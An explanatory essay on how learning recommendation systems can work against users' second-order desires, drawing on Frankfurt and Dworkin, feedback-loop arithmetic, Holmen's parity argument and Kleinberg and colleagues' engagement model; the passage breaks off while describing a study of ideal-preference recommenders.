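# How recommendation systems that learn from users can violate autonomy by acting on what people want to want

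## First-order desires, second-order desires and autonomy

A recommendation system, or recommender, is software that selects and orders items to suggest to a user, such as videos, products, news stories or meals. Most recommenders in everyday use are learning recommenders, which change their suggestions according to how users respond. Philosophers have asked whether such software can violate autonomy, meaning a person's governing of her choices by her own desires and reasons. Some of that discussion concerns false information or the tracking of personal data. Another part starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Someone can want a thing and also want not to want it, and a suggestion that satisfies the first desire may work against the second.

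Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe recommenders as algorithms that pick suggestions from a catalogue, using personal information or the past choices of the user and of people like her. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, writes that a recommender determines what the user sees first and what she sees next. Much of its persuasive power comes from controlling that order. Hardly anyone scrolls through four hundred dishes, so most people choose from the handful at the top of the screen. The suggestions also tend to suit the user and arrive when she would welcome help. Brown remarks that advice is usually a relief to someone who has to choose. This influence requires no argument or deceit, and it is not bad in itself. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to choose in line with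 their own goals once a recommender has removed the irrelevant options.

Nadia, a hypothetical user, orders dinner through a meal app several evenings a week. She often wants a burger, but she wishes she wanted one less often and looked forward to the lentil stew. The app learns from its users what to recommend, and it is good at suggesting burgers.

### Frankfurt's account

The vocabulary of first-order and second-order desires comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures with minds. Many animals have desires, and some even appear to deliberate, so he looked for the difference in the structure of the will. He thought only human beings form second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have.

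A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it, such as Nadia's desire to eat a burger. Frankfurt uses "want" broadly, so a person can want something without feeling anything in particular, without knowing that she wants it, or while wanting something else more. People usually have several first-order desires at once, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves a person all the way to action her "will". Her will may differ from what she intended. If Nadia opens the app with a settled intention to order the stew but orders the burger, her will was the desire for the burger.

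A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt distinguished two kinds, using the example of a physician who treats drug addicts. The physician thinks he would help his patients better if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to feel a desire for the drug. He does not want that desire to move him to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he could not. By contrast, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls this second kind of desire, the wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you, a second-order volition.

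Nadia wants to crave burgers less often, which is a second-order desire. When the craving does come, she wants to act on her desire for the stew instead, which is a second-order volition. Frankfurt would add that she must already have some desire for the stew in order to want to act on it. The volition can be satisfied without the other second-order desire. An app that kept burgers off her screen after six o'clock might stop her from acting on the craving without making it any rarer.

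In Frankfurt's account, a second-order desire need not be wiser or more virtuous than a first-order one. He says in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously and need not form them from a moral point of view. Nadia's second-order desire might come from her doctor, her bank balance or something she half remembers reading about cattle, but it counts because it is her preference about her own will.

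Frankfurt's best-known illustration is a set of three drug addicts. All three have the same physiological condition and the same irresistible craving.

Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. The addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one he acts on. Because he sides with that desire, Frankfurt argues, he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is "a force other than his own", even though the craving is literally his.

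A wanton, in Frankfurt's sense, is a creature with no second-order volitions. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can sometimes act wantonly. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires to take the drug and to refrain from it, but he has no stake in which desire prevails. He may reason carefully about where to get the drug and how to pay for it, but he never considers whether he wants to have the will he has.

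Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt argues that the man's will is not free, because the craving would drive him to the drug whether or not he approved. But he does approve, so he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", and he may be morally responsible for taking it. Frankfurt distinguishes freedom of action, which is being free to do what one wants to do, from freedom of the will, which is being free to want what one wants to want. A person can therefore act freely, in the sense that matters for responsibility, without having a free will.

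Frankfurt thought people could act in line with their second-order desires without effort. For example, some people who want to be kind act from kindness without forethought or struggle. He also thought people could be unclear about their second-order desires, which can conflict or involve self-deception just as first-order desires can. People can also have desires of a third order or higher, but Frankfurt held that a person who commits herself decisively to a first-order desire has settled any questions that might arise at higher orders.

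### Dworkin's addition

Frankfurt was writing about free will, and Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, used similar ideas to build a theory of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from the closely related idea of autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that lead a person to act. It also allows that a person can be autonomous in one part of life and not in another. Addicted smokers, for example, are autonomous in general, even if some of them cannot control their smoking. Similarly, a meal app could undermine Nadia's autonomy over what she eats for dinner even if she remains autonomous in general.

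For Dworkin, a desire is a person's own when she identifies with it on reflection. The textbook *Exotic Journeys* quotes an example from his essay "Autonomy and Behavior Control". A man wants to learn to ski and thinks this is a simple desire. He then realizes that he wants to ski because he envies a brother who has always excelled at sports. He can now wish that he did not have this motive, or he can reaffirm it. Dworkin asks what attitude people take to the influences that motivate them. He does not require them to invent their desires from nothing, which is impossible.

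Other people can shape that attitude too, so Dworkin added a second condition, which he calls procedural independence. According to the summary of *The Concept of Autonomy* (Dworkin, 1981), the process of identification "must itself meet certain procedural constraints". As quoted in *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), Dworkin requires that other influences not make this process "in some way alien to the individual". *Exotic Journeys* illustrates the condition with a smoker who approves of his own desire to smoke, in a country where the government and the tobacco industry have deliberately withheld the evidence of harm. He identifies with the desire, but the approval may not really be his, because other people controlled the information he could reflect on.

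Procedural independence concerns how someone came to approve of a desire, not what the desire is for. A woman who reflects on her liking for burgers, with decent information and nobody trying to influence her, and is happy to keep it is as autonomous as anyone who prefers lentils. Philosophers dispute both of Dworkin's conditions, and some doubt that second-order desires are any more a person's own than first-order ones. Still, Vice, a critic of the theory, reports that the philosopher John Christman calls what Dworkin and Frankfurt share the "core" account of personal autonomy.

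Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish the features that make someone an autonomous agent from her right to be treated as one. A system can violate that right even when it leaves those features intact, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a website may try to mislead its visitors but fail to fool the experienced ones. They still decide for themselves, but they have a complaint about how the site treated them.

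### Three routes of influence

A meal app can bear on Nadia's desires in at least three ways.

A recommendation system can help a first-order desire prevail over a second-order one. Nadia opens a food-ordering app at half past eight, tired and meaning to order the stew. The burger she had last Thursday is at the top of the screen, with a photograph, a discount and a button that repeats the order in one tap. The stew is two screens down. She already wanted both dishes and had a view about which desire should prevail, so the app has not given her a new desire. The layout changes how strongly she wants each dish at the moment of ordering and how much effort each takes to order. Brown calls agreement between the two levels of desire "volitional alignment", and counts giving in to bad habits as a way of not being oneself.

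When Nadia orders the burger, she resembles the unwilling addict because she acts on a different desire from the one she wanted to act on. But Frankfurt stipulated that the addict always succumbs to his craving, while Nadia orders the stew on some evenings, so she can sometimes have the will she wants. If the app keeps repeating whatever screen arrangement sold the last burger, this mismatch between her desires could become a regular part of her week.

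The app can also give a user no occasion to form a second-order desire. Nadia has a view about her desire for burgers, but none about her desire for the milkshake that the app began adding to her suggested basket in March and that she now drinks most nights. She may carefully compare flavours and work out whether the large is better value, but she is then deliberating about how to satisfy the desire rather than whether to act on it, which Frankfurt's wanton can do too.

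Occasions to reflect matter because people have not already formed opinions about all their motives. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her frustration surfaces only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself working as a lawyer, and thinking about the question leads her to endorse a desire to be a painter. Nadia's checkout takes her from suggestion to payment in eight seconds, with nothing to prompt that kind of reflection. People can act just as they would wish without forethought, so not every thoughtless purchase is a problem. Nadia loses something only if she would have formed a view when prompted. Even then, it is less clear that the lack of a prompt wrongs her than it is in the burger case, where the app works against a preference she actually has.

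Finally, the app could change the second-order desire itself. Suppose that for a year it shows burgers with captions about treating yourself, cheerful reviews from regulars and a badge for Nadia's fiftieth order, while it lists the stew under "light options" and presents it as the virtuous choice. Nadia gradually comes to think that her wish to want fewer burgers was fussy and a bit joyless, and she drops it. Now she wants burgers and is content to want them, so her desires at the two levels agree.

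On Frankfurt's account alone, Nadia orders freely and of her own free will, as the willing addict does. In a footnote, Frankfurt considered a willing addict whom another person had deliberately made an addict. He concluded that both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. But that person produced the addict's craving, while Nadia's app has helped to produce her approval of her desire, so the relevant test is Dworkin's procedural independence. If the year of captions and badges shaped her reflection in a way that makes it alien to her, her approval does not show that the desire is her own.

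This kind of influence is the hardest to detect, because afterwards the person approves. When the app tips Nadia towards a burger she wishes she did not want, she regrets it and would tell a researcher that she wants to see fewer burgers. She neither objects to the milkshake nor approves of it, but a researcher's question might start her thinking. Once her second-order desire has changed, she would sincerely say that she is happy with what the app shows her, and the company would count her as a satisfied customer. To detect the change, someone would need a record of what she wanted to want a year earlier. Even that record would show only that she had changed her mind, which people often do for good reasons. She might have discovered that she never much liked lentils, or decided that she had been too hard on herself. Those cases differ from the one with the badges in what caused the change,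 and Nadia may be no better able than anyone else to identify the cause.

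## How a system that learns differs from a preprogrammed tool

Nadia's meal app adjusts to what its users order, whereas a preprogrammed tool follows rules that its maker fixed in advance, however the user responds. Examples of preprogrammed tools include an alphabetical menu and an app that always puts the burger first because the restaurant paid for the spot. Either could nudge Nadia towards a dish she wishes she did not want, so a system can work against a second-order desire without learning. Whether learning makes this worse depends partly on what a recommender learns and what its makers still decide.

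### From catalogue to screen

Platforms keep the details of their recommenders secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common design, based on company blogs, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. First, automated moderation filters remove or flag items that break the law or the platform's policies, such as pirated films or health misinformation. These filters typically remove the same items for everyone. Next, candidate generation cuts a catalogue of perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest a particular user. On platforms where people follow one another, the candidates are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. On other platforms, a smaller version of the main model, which needs less computation, often picks them.

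The ranking stage then scores each candidate and sorts them from highest to lowest. Because it scores each item separately, the top ten could all concern the same scandal, so a re-ranking stage adjusts the order for variety. Instagram, for example, penalises successive posts by the same author in its Explore view. The user sees the items at the top of the resulting list.

Brown quotes a simplified version of the scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

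Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

"Pr" means probability, and dwell time is how long the user spends looking at the item. The terms with a plus sign predict engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as likes and shares. The terms with a minus sign estimate how likely the item is to belong to a category the platform wants to demote.

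Suppose Nadia also scrolls through a video feed, and the system is ranking two videos for her. One is a calm lesson on cooking lentils. The models predict a 10% chance that she will like it, a 2% chance that she will comment and a 1% chance that she will share it, with an expected dwell time of 0.5 minutes and a 2% probability that the video is clickbait. Its score is 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 − 0.20, or 2.06. The other video shows two chefs shouting at each other. For this one, the models predict a 5% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a comment and a 4% chance of a share, with an expected dwell time of 0.6 minutes and a 10% probability of clickbait. It scores 2.15 and ranks first. If someone at the company raised the clickbait penalty from 10 to 12, the lentil video would rank first, with 2.02 against 1.95.

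The formula combines fixed and learned parts. The probabilities come from machine-learning models that platforms train on records of past engagement. Brown adds that a user's past behaviour counts for more than her age, location or contacts in deciding which other users she resembles, so the behaviour of similar users helps determine what Nadia sees. People often set the weights by judgement, and engineers revise them when priorities change or when a redesign changes what a signal means. If they enlarge the like button, for example, more people press it and a like reveals less. But Thorburn and colleagues report that some platforms let software choose weights that maximise a broader measure, such as whether users keep coming back, and that Facebook personalises the weights to each user.

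Such systems can come to rely more on learning over time. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, recounts how Facebook's News Feed began in 2006 with engineers assigning fairly arbitrary points to features of posts. It became a machine-learning system that adapts to each person, so that people who click on more photos see more photos. A subscription feed is at the other extreme. It shows a post to the people who subscribed to whoever posted it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains. Real platforms mix these approaches.

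### The feedback loop

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, describe the interaction between a learning recommender and its user as a repeating cycle. The system chooses something to show. The user's response reveals something about her preferences and determines how well that choice scored. The system then updates its model of her and chooses again.

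In their account, the designer chooses what counts as success, such as clicks, and that goal stays fixed. The designer can also write the system's model of how to achieve it. Staff can refine the model by experiment, as Google did when it tested 41 shades of blue for its web links, or the software can keep learning while people use it. Software that keeps learning has to balance repeating what has worked against trying something else that might work better. Programmers call methods for managing this trade-off bandit algorithms, after a problem in probability theory about choosing between slot machines.

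Suppose Nadia's app can suggest only a burger or a salad, and she accepts 40% of burger suggestions and 20% of salad suggestions. A fixed tool suggests the two equally often. A system that learns spends 90% of its suggestions on whichever dish she has accepted at the higher rate so far, and picks between the two at random for the other 10%. Once it has enough data to tell that she accepts burgers more often, it suggests them 95% of the time (the 90% plus half of the random 10%).

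| Per 100 suggestions | Fixed tool | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Burger suggestions | 50 | 95 |
| Salad suggestions | 50 | 5 |
| Burger orders | 20 | 38 |
| Salad orders | 10 | 1 |
| All orders | 30 | 39 |

The company gets nine more orders, and Nadia eats nearly twice as many burgers and almost no salad. Nobody programmed that aim. The programmer wrote a rule about repeating whatever people accept, and the word "burger" need not appear anywhere in the code. Nor has Nadia changed. She accepts each dish at the same rate as before. (A learner might also raise its score by changing her tastes, but this one has not.)

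The outcome is also far more lopsided than her tastes. She is twice as likely to accept a burger as a salad, but she ends up ordering 38 times as many burgers as salads. The size of her preference hardly affects how often each dish is suggested. If she accepted 39% of salad suggestions, the learner would need much longer to establish which dish did better, but it would then still suggest burgers 95% of the time. In general, if a learner picks at random from *n* items in a fraction *e* of cases and otherwise picks the leading item, that item's share of suggestions is 1 − *e* + *e*/*n*, regardless of the size of its lead. Real recommenders are more complicated, and re-ranking for variety would soften the result, but any system that mostly repeats what has worked best will tend to turn a modest preference into a dominant one.

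All five salads come from the random trials. The app suggests them to collect data on Nadia, and these suggestions are also her only reminder of the salad.

A learner also doesn't necessarily keep up with changes in its user. Suppose that after 1,000 suggestions Nadia resolves to eat better and starts accepting half the salads she sees, but still accepts 40% of the burgers. By then the app has suggested salad about 50 times and recorded about 10 orders. If it averages over her whole history, it needs about 100 more salad suggestions before the salad's average catches up with the burger's. At five salads per hundred suggestions and ten suggestions an evening, that takes 2,000 suggestions, or 200 evenings. A learner that gave more weight to recent responses would catch up sooner, but it might still show burgers for several weeks to someone who had come to prefer salad.

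### What learning might change morally

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, considers the sceptical view that people have always coerced, persuaded and dominated one another, and that a new tool for doing so is not in itself a new threat. Danaher therefore looks for differences in effect rather than in form.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea of a nudge, a way of arranging options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything or much changing their economic incentives. In their standard example, a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the cake. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. He calls this an adaptive choice architecture and points out that it is common online, where a page can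 differ between visitors or between visits by the same person.

Yeung calls this a "hypernudge". She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces a driver to do anything, but the hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps responds to a missed turn by working out a new route from the car's position and the current traffic. In Yeung's account, a hypernudge changes in response to what the individual does and to trends across all users, and it sends data back to whoever runs it.

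A system can personalise its influence without learning from the user. Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, gives the example of text messages that encouraged American students to apply for financial aid. A short script followed a fixed rule, checking each student's progress and sending a reminder to begin, to finish or to gather the remaining documents. Mills therefore reserves the word "hypernudge" for a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Even that definition covers some systems that learn little about the user, such as a navigation program that can reroute a driver who misses a turn without learning why she misses turns.

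A system that learns can fit its influence to each person's weaknesses. A cake at eye level tempts only the people who like cake. An adaptive cafeteria could show cake to one visitor, crisps to the next, and a discount to someone who buys nothing without one. There is evidence that fitting a message to a person makes it more effective. Burr and colleagues cite a set of online studies with 3.5 million people, in which advertisements matched to a person's extraversion or openness to experience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These studies concern personality rather than weakness, and Burr and colleagues note that most companies were not using such fine-grained methods.

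A system that fits its user well can also benefit them. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that reminds people of the bedtime they committed to, at a moment suited to them. Danaher is unsure whether personalisation helps or harms autonomy overall, because it could match suggestions to people's higher-order preferences but often seems to match their lower instincts instead. Nadia's app learns from the suggestions she accepts, which are for burgers.

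Learned influence also persists after a refusal, unlike a fixed nudge. As Mills remarks, a speed hump does not chase a driver who takes it at full speed. He imagines an official pursuing someone who has just declined to be an organ donor to ask whether they would donate only their kidneys. An adaptive system can follow up in a similar way, though more politely. If Nadia ignores the burger's photograph, the next screen can show a discount, and the one after that a note that her friends have ordered it. Each prompt might pass as an ordinary nudge because it is easy to refuse, but the refusals add up to what Mills calls the burden of avoidance. Often the only complete escape is to stop using the service, which is a small loss with a navigation app but may be a large one with a platform where one's friends are.

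People can often defend themselves against a fixed influence by learning the rule once. A parent who knows that supermarkets put sweets by the till can choose another till. It is harder to allow for a rule that changes with one's own behaviour and that of millions of strangers. Mills cites a Facebook engineering manager's 2013 statement that the News Feed drew on as many as 100,000 variables. Even if users could set some of the weights, he argues, they might not understand how the platform had calculated the quantities they were weighting. Susser adds that people stop noticing tools they use well. When they order dinner, for example, they think about the dinner rather than the tool they are using to order it.

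This difficulty is real but easy to overstate. Nadia cannot work out why a particular burger appeared on a particular Tuesday, but she can learn that the app will show her more of whatever she orders. Knowing this, she might search for the stew by name, or avoid tapping on burgers out of curiosity. She still would not know which photograph, price or hour of the evening had become effective at influencing her, which is what she would most need to allow for.

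Finally, a system that learns can produce effects that no designer chose. Brown recounts that in 2018 Black users of Netflix reported that its film recommendations seemed to target their race. He treats this as an unintended result of optimising for engagement. The software had found a pattern that increased engagement, and the pattern happened to track race. A system may also learn categories that people would not recognise, such as users who recently bought a novelty sweater. Unchosen effects can also arise without learning. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that some of the emergent effects that worry people on social media do not involve algorithms at all.

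The same process could remove opportunities to reflect. Suppose one version of Nadia's checkout asks "Still in the mood for this?" and some people think again and cancel. If that version sells fewer meals, a system that learns from sales will drop it. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that customers shouldn't think again, or ever finding out that the question helped them do so. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. But a company that measures success by orders, and lets software find whatever increases them, can foresee that the software will sometimes remove chances to reflect.

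### Holmen's parity argument

Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalised advertising is no worse for autonomy than generic advertising. He compares two retailers that each have a bread maker that is not selling. One sends advertisements to random email addresses. The other uses data on people's demographics and recent online behaviour to identify the most likely buyers, sends advertisements only to them, and makes the bread maker more prominent on its website when they visit. Holmen rejects several arguments that personalisation adds a further wrong to autonomy. He sets aside privacy and does not deny that personalised advertising might be harmful or exploitative.

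One objection to recommendation systems is that companies predict what people want without their consent. Holmen replies with the example of a shoe shop. A regular customer who always buys shoes with laces picks a pair that comes without any, and the shop assistant, remembering his earlier purchases, offers him a selection of laces. The assistant predicted his preferences without asking and plainly did nothing wrong. Holmen sees no reason why the same prediction should be wrong when an algorithm makes it.

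He is right about prediction, and the objection in that form still fails when the system learns, because the assistant learned too. But a learner also has to try things on people to find out what works, which Mills calls the burden of experimentation. His examples include reports that Google Maps has sent drivers on slower routes to gather data about poorly mapped roads, and Facebook's experiment on users' moods, which altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people. An assistant who varied her sales pitch on each visit and noted which version made this customer spend most would be harder to regard as merely helpful. Consent seems to matter here because the trials might burden the person, though most, like an occasional unwanted salad, are a very small burden.

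Another argument is that personalised advertisements narrow people's options. Holmen separates the concern about information from the concern about the options themselves. On information, he replies that well-informed advertisements will tend to show products that suit the person's preferences and values, and that nobody ever chooses with full information anyway. He also replies that people still have other options, since an advertisement for one shampoo does not stop anyone from buying another. The objection might hold if people came to believe they had no alternatives, but he knows of no evidence that personalised advertising does this. It may also tell people about alternatives they had not heard of.

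Holmen's reply about options also works for a learning system. Nadia's salad is still on the menu at the same price, and she can search for it. His reply about information is weaker, because it assumes that better-informed suggestions will match people's values as well as their preferences, and the learner in the example matches only what Nadia accepts. The narrowing also compounds. Holmen's retailer chooses an audience, but a learner's suggestions determine what data it collects next, so a dish that falls behind gets few chances to recover. The remaining objection is modest. Even if a learner leaves an option available, it can make that option rare on the screen of someone who would endorse it, and keep it rare.

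Holmen gives most attention to the exploitation of weaknesses. He adds a second, more expensive bread maker to both cases, which makes the ordinary one look like good value. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to judge a price against the first one seen. He argues that since both retailers use anchoring, both do the same wrong, if it is a wrong. Critics reply that a personalised appeal to bias is harder to detect, and they cite Yeung on the opacity of machine learning. Holmen answers that generic advertising could be just as opaque. His example is an algorithm that rewrites an advertisement to play on any of a hundred biases and then sends it to a random list of people. He concludes that the opacity would come from the algorithm's technical makeup, not from personalisation.

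That argument supports parity between personalised and generic advertising, but it also supports much of the worry about systems that learn. If the problem is how the algorithm is built, a system that keeps revising its methods may well be less transparent than one with a fixed rule, whether or not it targets individuals.

Holmen also considers whether a company with a profile of each consumer's biases and most vulnerable moments could exploit more people than it could with one message for all. He accepts that more violations would make personalised advertising worse on grounds of autonomy. But he thinks it is an open empirical question whether companies can build and use such profiles effectively, and he cites research in which people responded less to advertisements that seemed to use their information inappropriately.

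A system that learns weakens both doubts. No one has to build a psychological profile, because the software need only record which suggestions work on whom and when. If Nadia gives in most easily at half past eight, when she is tired, her orders will show the pattern. Consumer backlash may also protect her less. If an approach makes people uneasy enough to stop buying, the system will shift towards approaches that work equally well without the unease. This argument concerns what such systems would tend to do and does not establish how often they do it. The personality studies show that tailoring can increase clicks and purchases, but an extra purchase does not necessarily violate anyone's autonomy.

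Holmen leaves his opponents three choices. They can appeal to intuition alone, condemn generic advertising too and then explain why the layout of a shop is acceptable, or stop objecting on grounds of autonomy. A critic of learning recommenders can instead accept that personalised advertising is no worse for autonomy than generic advertising, and object to the system's learning from feedback. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, comes closer to this position, arguing that nudging by AI is more likely than traditional nudging to impair autonomy because it makes manipulation and infantilisation worse. Fritzen borrows from Dworkin's later work the idea that an autonomous person must be able to ask whether she identifies with her reasons for acting. A system that drops whatever makes customers hesitate could make that question harder to raise over time, whereas a fixed cafeteria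 layout leaves it about as easy to raise on the hundredth visit as on the first.

Danaher also thinks this time may be different, mainly because of scale and speed. People can often spot a human persuader and adapt before he changes tactics, but they cannot easily do this with software that updates faster than they can follow. He is less convinced that a few technology companies now hold unprecedented power over people's choices, since the Catholic Church once shaped the options of many Europeans from birth to death.

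### When the fixed tool is worse

A learner's effects depend on the person using it, which sometimes counts in its favour. Per 100 suggestions, the app that always suggests the burger because the restaurant paid sells Nadia 40 burgers and no salads. From her point of view, this is slightly worse than the learner, which sells her 38 burgers and one salad. The difference is much larger for someone with the opposite tastes, who accepts 40% of salads and 20% of burgers. The paid app sells her 20 burgers and no salads, while the learner sells her 38 salads and one burger.

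Fixed influences often fail people who are not typical. Mills mentions a nudge that encouraged saving by playing on the tendency to discount the future. A minority misread the message as permission to spend more now. A system that responded to feedback might have stopped sending them the message, if the feedback measured how much they saved rather than whether they opened it.

Some fixed designs also coerce or mislead people more plainly than a learned ranking does. Burr and colleagues count an advertisement that a user cannot skip as a mild form of coercion, and it requires no learning by the system. Susser reports that the ride-hailing company Uber once showed drivers coloured maps of demand with the exact extra pay on offer in each area. In October 2015 the company kept the colours but removed the exact figures. Drivers had learned to head for the red areas, and the new map encouraged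 them to keep doing so without showing exactly what they would earn. The drivers had learned the rule and allowed for it, but the company used their habit against them by changing the design once.

Still, a fixed design is easier to correct. Uber could have restored the figures, and the meal app's developers could delete the line of code that puts the sponsored burger first. The learning system has no such line. It shows Nadia burgers because she orders them, so to change the result the company would have to make the system count something other than orders.

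## Why behaviour does not show what users want to want

To measure something other than orders, the company would need other data, and most of what a platform holds about its users is behaviour. The database records Nadia's burger order the same way whether she looked forward to it all day or gave in at half past eight. The sales figures still look healthy if the app strengthens a desire she rejects, or gives her no occasion to form a view about a desire.

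### Twelve seconds of video

Brown argues that recommenders work against second-order desires "by design", because they rely on behavioural signals that correlate poorly with those desires. He imagines scrolling past one video and stopping for twelve seconds on the next. The platform will probably now show him more videos like the second one, but he can think of six explanations for the twelve seconds, and he wants more such videos only if the first is true. He may enjoy them and want more. The video may have just caught his eye. In that case, he might have no preference about which kind he sees, might think this kind a waste of time and prefer the kind he skipped, or might think both kinds a waste of time and prefer a third. He may not have watched at all, because his spouse was talking to him. Or he may have hate-watched it.

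In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen criticised the assumption of revealed preference, that people's choices show what they prefer. Brown reports that Sen thought inferring preferences takes more than the "mere observation of actual choices" and requires other sources, such as introspection and discussion. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of AI systems in general. Preferences inferred from behaviour mix a person's values with impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and the data does not show which is which.

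A single view is weak evidence, but platforms have thousands of views per person, which solves the problem for some of Brown's six explanations. A talkative spouse interrupts videos of every kind, so over a year the interruptions roughly cancel out. But if eye-catching videos catch him every time, more data will strengthen the evidence that he stops for them without adding any evidence about whether he would like to.

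There is also a gap between Brown's premise and his conclusion. If behaviour simply carried no information about second-order desires, a recommender would satisfy them about as often as chance allowed. To work against them, it needs signals that favour the desires people reject. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) fills this gap by noting that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions rather than reflection. Brown quotes an example from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar of someone who falls for headlines about what a 1990s celebrity looks like now but would rather not be drawn to them. The platform records her clicks, but not her wish to be less distractible unless she does something about it. How much this matters depends on how often impulse and judgement conflict, and on what content the platform has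 to show.

### A model with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out when users' behaviour fails to show what they want to want. They assume a platform that wants its users to be better off but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from greed.

Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having two decision-making parts. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item just watched. "System 2" looks ahead and judges whether the time is well spent. After each item, system 1 makes the user continue to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. The researchers call *p* the "moreishness" of the content, a word often used of snacks such as crisps.

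Three other quantities matter. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability *q*. While the interest lasts, an item is worth *v* on average. *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. She wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each gives her a net gain of *v* − *W*. Once her interest has run out, system 1 may keep her there for a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost *W* each. Adding the two phases gives her expected session length, E[T], and her expected net benefit, E[S]:

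E[T] = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

E[S] = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second figure would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she does not visit, so both are zero.

For Nadia's video feed, *q* = 0.8, *v* = 1.6 and *W* = 1. She wants five videos on average and gains 0.6 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform increases only the videos' moreishness.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Nadia |
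|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement is always highest at the level where visiting is worth nothing to the user.

Suppose instead that the platform finds videos that hold her considered interest for longer, so that *q* rises to 0.875 while *p* stays at zero. She again watches eight videos on average, but her net benefit is 4.8. The platform cannot distinguish this improvement from the change that left her with no net benefit if it looks only at average session length.

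Moreishness can be good for users, because the things that grab people are sometimes also better. If each video's value rises with its moreishness, say *v* = 1.6 + 0.8*p*, Nadia does best at *p* = 0.5, where she watches six videos and gains 4. She gains only 3 from videos with no pull. But a platform that maximises session length will raise *p* to about 0.87, where she watches eleven or twelve videos and gains nothing.

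Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, it must either be more moreish, prompting a stronger impulse to continue, or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second possibility does not involve impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video keeps people watching because they have not yet learned what they came for.

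They also prove a result in the platform's favour. If moreishness never exceeds some small number *a*, and the value of every kind of content lies within *b* of some typical value *v₀*, then maximising engagement reduces the user's benefit by at most 2*b* × E[T] + *a*(*v₀* + *b*)/(1 − *a*), where E[T] is the session length under the content that is best for her. With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.05, *v₀* = 1.6 and a session of five videos, the loss is at most about 0.7, out of a possible benefit of around 3. They compare the platform to a party host, who can safely keep refilling the salad bowl but should be more careful about refilling the crisps.

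This qualifies Brown's claim. Behaviour misleads most where content is moreish, and some behaviour is more informative than session length. For example, if a change to the feed lengthens sessions but fewer people come back, the platform has reason to suspect that the change increased moreishness.

The model's simplifications also probably make the platform look better than it is. Its users predict correctly how long they will overrun, so they leave before a visit does them net harm. Someone who underestimated her overrun would keep coming back even though the visits did her net harm. The model's users also have fixed tastes, whereas real people form habits. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones, but in Frankfurt's terms, the far-sighted desire is more her own only if she sides with it, and not everyone does.

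### What happens when someone asks

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommenders for actual and ideal preferences and compared them. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. They used these answers to train models that predicted a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten articles from that person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42.

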